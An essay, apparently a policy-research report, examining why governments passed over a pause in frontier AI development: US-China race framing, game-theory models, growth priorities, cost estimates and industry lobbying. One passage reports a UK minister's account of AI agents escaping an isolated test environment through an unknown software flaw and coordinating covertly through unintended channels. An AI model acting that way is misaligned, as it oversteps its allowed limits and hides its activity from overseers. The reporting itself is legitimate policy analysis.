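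Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest statement from a senior official. In a May 2025 interview in Rome for *The New York Times*, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

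Vance's answer combines the fear that China would continue with the fear of what its lead would mean. It is good evidence that competition influenced how he thought about a pause, although Douthat had mentioned the arms race in his question. Vance also raised China's response as a question. He did not say that China would refuse to pause, or what the United States should do if China agreed.

Two months later the White House published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). According to its first line, the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The opening page quotes Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites another line, that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The plan's three pillars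 are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*).

The plan does not discuss a pause. It does address some dangers, giving priority to testing models, to biosecurity and to interpretability, which is research into how models work internally, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. The omission counts as neglect because the vice president had answered a question about a pause that spring, but it is harder to say that competition caused it. Officials who wanted fast AI development for the sake of growth could have written the same plan and used the race to justify it.

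Both Republicans and Democrats describe AI development as a competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden's farewell address, in which he warned of new threats from AI and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

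The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to beat China in AI, but for different reasons. Transformer reports that influential Biden officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A pause in training is less obviously disastrous if the aim is market share, because American companies could go on selling the chips and models they already had, at least until customers found something better elsewhere. The commitment to winning may have survived the change of reasons because both administrations wanted a general lead over China, or because officials chose the goal first and the reasons afterward.

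### Two games

Whether competition rules out a joint pause depends on how dangerous the two governments think AI is. A simple game shows why. The United States and China each choose to stop or to race. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 3. A country that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 2.

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other stops and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer to stop together and get 3.

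Now suppose that whenever at least one country races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that gives each country a payoff of −10 instead. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. The other payoffs change in the same way.

| Choices | Payoffs with no risk of catastrophe (US, China) | Payoffs with a 20% risk (US, China) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
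| Only the US races | 5, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Only China races | 0, 5 | −2, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | −0.4, −0.4 |

With the 20% risk, the game is a stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. A country now prefers to stop if it expects the other to stop, because it gets 3 instead of 2, but it still prefers to race if it expects the other to race, because it gets −0.4 instead of −2. It is stable for both to stop or for both to race, and which outcome the countries reach depends on trust.

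With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe, p, passes 2/15, or about 13%. Above that level, a country should stop if it thinks the chance that the other will stop is greater than (2 − 2p)/13p. It must be about 62% confident that the other will stop if the risk is 20%, but only about 15% confident if the risk is 50%. Officials who think catastrophe is more likely can therefore accept a pause with much less trust in the other country.

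One government's fear is not enough to bring about a pause. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, Beijing still prefers racing alone, with an expected value of 4.25, to stopping together, with a value of 3. Knowing this, Washington races too. The two would pause only if a treaty set penalties large enough to make racing unattractive, or if Beijing became more worried.

The risk may also rise when a second country joins the race, because each country has less time for precautions. If it rises from 20% to 40%, the value of racing when the rival also races is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8, which is worse than the −2 from stopping alone. In that case, the United States would still lose its lead by pausing unilaterally, but pausing would be the better choice.

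Officials who see no danger may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. If they expect AI to bring large benefits and a pause to prevent nothing, they might value stopping together at 1 rather than 3. Both countries would then prefer racing to pausing together, and neither would want a treaty even if it fully trusted the other. In that case, disbelief in the danger stops officials from considering a joint pause, even if they cite competition with China as the reason.

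Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the strong case for racing should see the race as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. An AI system able to overpower another great power's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would bring a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which would also make it hardest to control. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, but a weaker one to officials who want a commercial and technological lead and do not expect superintelligence soon.

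Vance's answer to Douthat is consistent with either game, because in both, a country that expects its rival to race will race too. To tell which game he had in mind, an interviewer would have to ask what he would do if he were sure that China had stopped.

### More teams and more information

The two games treat racing as a yes-or-no choice, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets competitors choose how careful to be. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster.

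Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is their enmity toward the winner. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is close to the attitude in Vance's remark about enslavement.

If none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth the team's safety level times e, the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes disaster more likely if it does win. These effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore choose less safety when there are more of them or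 when enmity is greater. They choose more when μ is larger, because differences in skill then matter more to who wins and a team gains little by cutting safety.

Information increases the risk of disaster. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
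|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams gamble on low safety. When they know everyone's, the leader cuts its safety if the second team is close behind. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a large and visible lead can be careful. Halving the enmity reduces the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

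Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, a weak and reckless team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

A joint pause would require each country to let the other monitor it, but inspectors would mainly need to learn whether a country was training forbidden models, not how good its researchers were. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities therefore seems a weaker objection to a pause than it first appears. Their model also leaves out binding agreements and the option to stop. They say coordination could let teams escape the equilibrium, and recommend building trust and merging projects.

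Their results depend on the number of teams, regardless of country. Several American companies compete at the frontier, so the United States could reduce the danger without China's consent by merging or restraining some of them. It would have to keep enough of its lead that the remaining companies did not think China was close behind.

### Governments that are not in the race

Competition with China explains the US government's position well, but Britain and Canada have no lead over China to lose. If competition explains why they passed over a pause, it must do so indirectly.

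A British pause would have just as little effect if the United States and China were close allies. But competition between them may still affect British policy through Britain's alliance with the United States. British ministers may want the United States to win because they expect to be safer under an American lead, a view encouraged by the phrase "and its allies" in the American plan. Or, like Baroness Neville-Jones, they may expect Washington to refuse an international pause and see no point in proposing one.

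None of this explains why either government would not study a joint pause. A country outside the race would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but has no chance of winning. It therefore has more reason than the United States or China to want both to stop, and it could say so without giving up a lead.

Fear of China also poorly explains Britain's conduct. Britain invited China to Bletchley, and Triolo describes its focus on safety as steadfast while the superpowers competed. In its January 2026 reply to Lord Hunt, the government discussed data centers, start-ups and skills, not China. In Canada, the AI minister Evan Solomon said in June 2025 that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the technology's economic benefits. Both governments' stated reasons concern growth more than rivalry. Attributing their choices to competition would require internal papers showing that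 officials dropped the idea of a pause because of the American position.

### Is the race real?

Some researchers think that talk of a race is largely a political device. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, as arguing that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. The actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Many of the people who promote the story profit from it through investments or looser rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

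American military spending gives this view some support. AI accounts for about 1% of the US defense budget, according to a summary of an interview by Luisa Rodriguez. Her guest described competition over adopting AI rather than an arms race. A government convinced that AI would decide the balance of power might be expected to spend more. But private companies pay for most frontier development in the United States, so the defense budget is a poor measure of what officials believe.

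The Biden administration's chip controls are the best evidence that officials believed their argument about China and did not use it only as an excuse to please the industry. The controls cost American companies sales in China, and Nvidia called such controls misguided. The Trump administration's record is more mixed, since Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

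Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, a mistaken belief in a race can still explain why American officials passed over a pause. Such a belief can also be self-fulfilling. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 said the opening line of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Competition was a cause of the neglect if American officials believed in the race, but if they used it to defend rapid development that they already wanted for economic reasons, or that companies had pressed for, those motives were the cause.

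## Economic growth and innovation priorities

A government might refuse a pause for the sake of jobs, investment and tax revenue even if no other country were developing AI. Unlike the fear of falling behind China, this motive is also a reason to refuse a joint pause, which would still delay whatever new models add to the economy. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden distinguished the two motives in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, saying that the United States fears falling behind China while the UK fears impeding growth (Hansard, 2026).

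Ministers often speak of "competitiveness", which blurs the distinction. A British minister may worry that AI companies will build in France or Texas rather than in Wales. That worry is about allies as much as China, but it too would no longer apply if every country paused.

### Growth in British policy

Britain called its approach to AI regulation "pro-innovation" in a March 2023 white paper, six months before the first scaling policy. The Labour government elected in 2024 put growth at the centre of its AI policy. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned the investor Matt Clifford to write the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published on 13 January 2025. Ministers agreed to take forward all 50 of Clifford's recommendations, and the government announced the same day that technology firms had committed to investing £14 billion and creating 13,250 jobs.

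Clifford wrote that if AI kept advancing, it could be the government's "single biggest lever" for achieving its goals, especially growth. He urged officials to be "on the side of innovators" and to make every regulator report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven growth. He also called investment in AI an asymmetric bet, in which doing too little seemed much riskier than doing too much. He wanted the government to protect citizens from the most significant risks, but his plan neglected the idea of a pause, never mentioning it even though the 2023 letter had come out nearly two years earlier.

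A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported that the government had completed 38 of the 50 actions. It credited five "AI growth zones", where the government speeds up the building of data centres, with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told a parliamentary committee that her first priority was to use science and technology to grow the economy.

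Ministers cited growth when peers asked them to stop superintelligence. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron urged the government to prevent its development in the UK and to champion an international ban. Lord Leong replied for the government that "trust is what turns safety into growth" and that safety "is not about stopping progress" (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later, Baroness Lloyd began her reply to Lord Hunt's question about a moratorium with AI's potential for science, public services and growth (Hansard, 2026). Neither minister estimated what a ban would cost.

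The AI incidents of summer 2026 best tested the government's priorities. On 7 September the AI minister made a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314; Narayan, 2026). He began with the hope that AI could "drive a new era of economic growth" and said that Britain must not watch the next technological revolution happen elsewhere. He then reported that AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend. One had used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and hundreds of others had coordinated over several days through unintended channels. All the incidents arose in testing or development, and Narayan thought existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

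Narayan's remedies are more informative than the order of his topics, since ministers often begin with their government's aims. He listed £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving agents, along with new security guidance and spending on cyber defence. He also warned that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety if its capabilities advanced faster than the means to control it. Advocates of a conditional pause start from the same premise, but Narayan concluded that Britain should invest in controlling AI while also investing in its use. The only halt he mentioned was at the AI Security Institute, which stopped the relevant activity after an incident of its own and investigated. He did not discuss whether developers should do the same.

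A month later, at the Labour Party conference, Narayan gave a reason that fits poorly with the growth explanation. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports him as saying that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer whom Breese quotes thought Narayan had overstated the law, because copyright owners can sue a developer but the law does not forbid training as such. If Narayan was right about the infrastructure, though, a domestic ban would have reduced British growth very little. Concern for growth could then explain his refusal only if he feared that a ban would deter investors in other kinds of AI.

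### Europe simplifies its rules

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report on the EU's weak competitiveness. He attributed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to technology and argued that heavy regulation held back innovative companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy and AI. The Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* likewise argues that long-term competitiveness requires simpler rules.

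The part on AI passed quickly. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, Parliament endorsed it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU published it as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later.

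The EU's AI Omnibus mainly delays parts of the AI Act. Most duties on stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus also adds prohibitions and gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most capable models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One new ban covers apps that make fake nude images of people. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

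Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had only gained time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry complained deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. Even so, the episode shows that the prospect of a small economic gain can persuade a government to act. The hoped-for saving from the whole package is about 0.03% of one year's EU output, and the EU reopened an AI law it had passed only two years earlier to pursue it.

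### The size of the American stake

The American economy has the most to lose from a pause. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) predicts that generative AI will start a new economic transformation and significantly increase productivity and growth. Although its subject is economics, it also quotes President Trump's promise to win the AI race, and so presents growth and rivalry together.

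Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth vary greatly. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In the first quarter of 2026, business investment, most of it in AI, added 1.48 percentage points to growth, while consumer spending added 1.08 (Fortune, 2026). An official who saw only these figures might conclude that a pause would cause a recession.

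The figures do not show what would have happened without AI. Furman said in 2025 that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to take such effects into account. He estimated that data-centre building had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock-market boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumed that imports, which do not add to GDP, made up three-quarters of the increase.

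Furman estimated that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second if the building boom ended and the AI stock gains vanished. He saw "nothing resembling a recession" in those results, but warned in *What If?* that the model he used tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly.

### Growth without new models

A six-month pause like the one the 2023 letter proposed would leave existing models in use. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity so far appears small. Firms could therefore keep finding uses for today's models during the pause.

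Clifford wrote in the British plan that the country would see "large benefits" from deploying existing frontier capabilities even if progress slowed. His largest figure, an extra £400 billion for the economy by 2030, is an estimate of what wider adoption could bring, taken from a study of Google's impact in the UK by the consultancy Public First. Kendall likewise wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. Clifford's hope for British companies at the frontier is harder to reconcile with a pause, although a halt to development beyond today's frontier would give trailing companies time to catch up.

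Some of the growth depends on better models. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model assume current tools save about 25% of labour costs on the tasks they help with, which could rise to 40% as systems improve. On those figures, existing tools provide five-eighths of the eventual saving. The share may be lower in science, where harder problems need more capable models. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* agreed that faster research and development had the most potential to raise GDP.

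### The cost of a six-month pause

Few people have tried to put a price on a pause. In September 2026 a forum user asked how much benefit each month would forgo and had not seen a great analysis of the question (Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*). A rough estimate for the United States is possible with five assumptions:

1. US GDP is $33.6 trillion a year, the figure that Furman's numbers imply.
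2. Developers stop training stronger models for six months but keep selling the ones they have.
3. A quarter of the boom's current boost to GDP disappears during those six months. The rest survives because companies still need data centres to run existing models.
4. Three-eighths of AI's future contribution to growth depends on better models, as the Penn Wharton figures suggest.
5. Progress then resumes at its old pace, six months behind schedule.

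The lost investment and stock-market wealth would cost 0.6% × 1/4 × 1/2 × $33.6 trillion, or about $25 billion. The cost of delaying later models depends on how much AI adds to growth. If it adds half a percentage point a year, the delay lowers GDP by 0.5% × 3/8 × 1/2, or about 0.09%, which is $32 billion a year. The total in the first year is at most $57 billion, about as much as the American economy produces in 15 hours.

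The second part of the estimate is more uncertain. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%. In the last row below, all the growth comes from new models, because existing ones could not plausibly produce so much.

| AI's addition to annual growth | Share that needs new models | Annual GDP lost to a six-month delay |
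|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 3/8 | $6 billion (0.02%) |
| 0.5 points | 3/8 | $32 billion (0.09%) |
| 2 points | 3/8 | $126 billion (0.4%) |
| 30 points | All | $5 trillion (15%) |

These annual losses would shrink if developers caught up after a pause. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a laboratory resumes with more of it and passes later milestones faster, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows in a mathematical model. The final delay is then shorter than the pause. But catching up also reduces the extra time a pause provides for safety work, and it could add danger if risk rises steeply with the speed of progress.

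Other effects could make a pause more expensive. If the whole boom stopped for six months, the first cost would rise from $25 billion to about $100 billion. Regulators might also delay harmless work. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) assumes a 15% slowdown in some research that a pause is not meant to cover. The greatest danger is a financial crash. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the capital spending of five large technology companies will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and surpass their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They and their partners increasingly borrow to build. If investors took a six-month pause as a sign of longer ones to come, share prices could fall and some of the debt could go bad, which Furman's model would capture poorly. A finance minister could reasonably worry more about a crash than about $32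 billion of delayed productivity.

At the highest projected growth rates, growth becomes a weaker reason to refuse a pause unless officials also think AI is very safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the choice of a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and could develop AI that would raise growth to 30% a year but might cause human extinction when it took over. With moderate risk aversion and a 3% annual discount rate, the planner would go ahead only if the chance of extinction were below 0.28%. This threshold applies to building such AI at all, whereas a short pause is justified only if it reduces the risk. But with stakes this large, even a small reduction could justify a six-month delay.

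### Rules that growth-minded governments accepted

Prioritising growth did not lead governments to reject every burden on AI companies. The EU kept its AI Act and added to the Act's bans while simplifying its rules. Britain gave the AI Security Institute £240 million in 2025 and called safe AI a "precondition for growth". Clifford himself wanted the institute to grow and the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models.

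Britain spent money on AI safety but did not impose binding duties on developers. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and Lord Colgrain complained in January 2026 that the government had stalled. On 3 February Lord Leong said that the government would legislate where necessary but "without stifling innovation", according to Hansard (2026). A peer then asked whether Britain might, like California, require developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong answered by citing the government's investment fund, its plan to train 10 million people and its support for small companies, as Westminster Brief (2026) records. Such a rule would cost far less than a pause. The growth motive therefore seems to have worked against binding rules on frontier developers in Britain generally, of which a pause was only the most demanding.

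The EU is a harder case for the growth explanation because it was willing to impose costs on developers. The explanation can still hold there if officials thought a pause would cost much more than the obligations they imposed. That belief is reasonable, but it better explains why a government would reject a pause than why it would not discuss one. A government convinced that a pause would be ruinous would have good reason to publish an estimate of the cost, and none of the British papers and replies described here contains one. Officials whose job was to speed up AI may instead have assumed that a pause would conflict with growth, and so seen no reason to study how to carry one out. If an unpublished Treasury estimate came to light, it would show that at least one government had calculated the cost.

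Governments that wanted growth could also have found a substitute for a pause attractive. Campos expected scaling policies to be that substitute, but a government institute that tests models without stopping their development also lets ministers promise both safety and investment. Baroness Lloyd's reply in January and Narayan's statement in September both relied on the AI Security Institute, and neither mentioned the companies' scaling policies. If anything substituted for a pause in Britain in 2026, it was more likely the institute than those policies.

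## Industry lobbying

Some of the growth figures ministers relied on came from companies whose AI development a pause would have stopped. Google, for example, commissioned the study behind Matt Clifford's £400 billion estimate. The lobbying explanation holds that AI companies and their investors used this kind of influence to keep governments from examining a pause.

The companies had a financial motive to oppose a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). If a pause would reduce the value of either company by 10%, or $100 billion, then lowering the chance of a pause by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $10 million to its shareholders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent less than that on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. A company would therefore gain from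 opposing even a very unlikely pause, if its spending could change the odds.

### Four routes of influence

Companies could keep a pause off the agenda by lobbying over the wording of laws, funding election campaigns, supplying the experts and evidence that officials rely on, or threatening to invest elsewhere.

| Route | Records it leaves | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying on a text | Lobbying registers, minutes, position papers, successive drafts of the law | Private conversations. American reports list bills and total spending, but not which side a company took |
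| Campaign money | Filings that name donors, sums and candidates | Donors to affiliated non-profits, and private warnings to candidates |
| Experts and evidence | Witness lists, advisory boards, job moves, footnotes in official papers | Informal advice, and what officials would have believed without it |
| Threat to invest elsewhere | Speeches, letters, minutes | Private threats, and threats that officials merely expect |

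Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts which kinds of influence mattered most in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, a few of them in Europe. Each interviewee picked the most relevant mechanisms from a list of possible ones.

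Experts in 15 interviews said AI companies influence policy through agenda-setting, or steering which problems and remedies officials consider. Experts cited advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews; influence through academics in 10; and companies' control over information about their own systems in nine. Experts in only four interviews thought donations were important at the time.

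The lobbying explanation depends on agenda-setting, but the interviewees' examples concerned other matters: promoting voluntary standards, drawing officials into technical detail, or warning that regulation would help China. Most interviewees also did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Under the study's definition, influence is capture only if it produces an outcome against the public interest, so an expert who thought a pause would be harmful would not call it capture even if companies had prevented one.

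The interviews are better evidence of which routes companies used than of how much each achieved. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and those are the people who would know what the companies were trying to prevent.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The clearest documentary evidence of direct lobbying comes from the EU, where freedom of information requests produced minutes and a company white paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on these documents to reconstruct what OpenAI asked for. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials that they feared the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties. In the seven-page white paper, sent that September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself and asked the EU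 to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work.

The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment but exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. An analyst at the campaign group Access Now thought this exemption was very close to what OpenAI wanted. However, Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, and OpenAI said that policymakers had requested its views. OpenAI probably helped to change some of the wording, but it still faced regulation, because Parliament gave developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build applications, new duties such as risk assessment.

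The white paper also described OpenAI's safeguards at length and suggested that these safeguards should keep its systems out of the high-risk class. OpenAI was therefore offering self-governance as a reason for lighter rules a year before Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy.

Commission officials met OpenAI again on 31 March 2023, nine days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter. The company demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and stressed the importance of "learning by operating", its phrase for releasing models and adjusting them as people use them. This is an argument against delaying releases, though not against halting training. Perrigo mentions no discussion of the letter at the meeting, but the full minutes may record some.

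Two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave. The EU went ahead with rules for foundation models anyway.

### France, Germany and Italy

Those rules came close to failing that autumn. At a technical meeting on 9 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, several governments opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). France, Germany and Italy then proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no sanctions (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023).

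Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had both argued against regulating foundation models, according to TIME. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a former French digital minister, led the company's lobbying, according to Fortune (2023). The constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023) and Taylor Wessing both attribute the three governments' position to pressure from these companies.

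But the German government already enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, and France wanted its own AI industry. Ministers who hope to build a national champion need little persuading to protect it. Comparing drafts from before and after the companies' meetings with ministers could show whether the companies changed the governments' position or only supplied arguments for it.

In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Two start-ups and three of the EU's largest governments failed to keep a compute threshold out of the law. However, crossing the threshold triggers testing and reporting rules rather than a halt.

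### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, came closer to a conditional pause than any other American bill. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and refrain from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though they could have continued training it.

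OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, opposed the bill. In an August letter to Wiener, OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported the bill.

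The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which could equally reflect a fear that companies would leave or pride in local industry. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires transparency but omits SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. That ban was the part of SB 1047 that most resembled a pause, and the companies' opposition may have removed it.

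### Registered lobbying

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Officials therefore heard far more from companies than from anyone else in the year when campaigners first asked for a pause.

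POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). A wider group of 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

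These totals are a poor measure of opposition to a pause, because they also cover lobbying on subjects such as data centers and chip exports, and some of the money comes from companies that favor more oversight. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, more than OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

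### Campaign money

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats before the November 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. A rival network, Public First (unrelated to the British consultancy of that name), has backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

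Leading the Future comes closer than any other industry campaign to opposing a pause directly. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes a Washington Post report that the campaign would oppose candidates "perceived as slowing" AI and wanted to quash the debate over whether AI might overpower humanity.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Molly White, who tracks the spending, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on regulation, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.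 If she is right, the main effect of the money would be on proposals that politicians decided not to make, which campaign filings cannot show.

The networks had little success in competitive general elections. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's affiliates put $4.8 million into a South Carolina Senate race and lost. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Not all of the money favored light regulation. By June, groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

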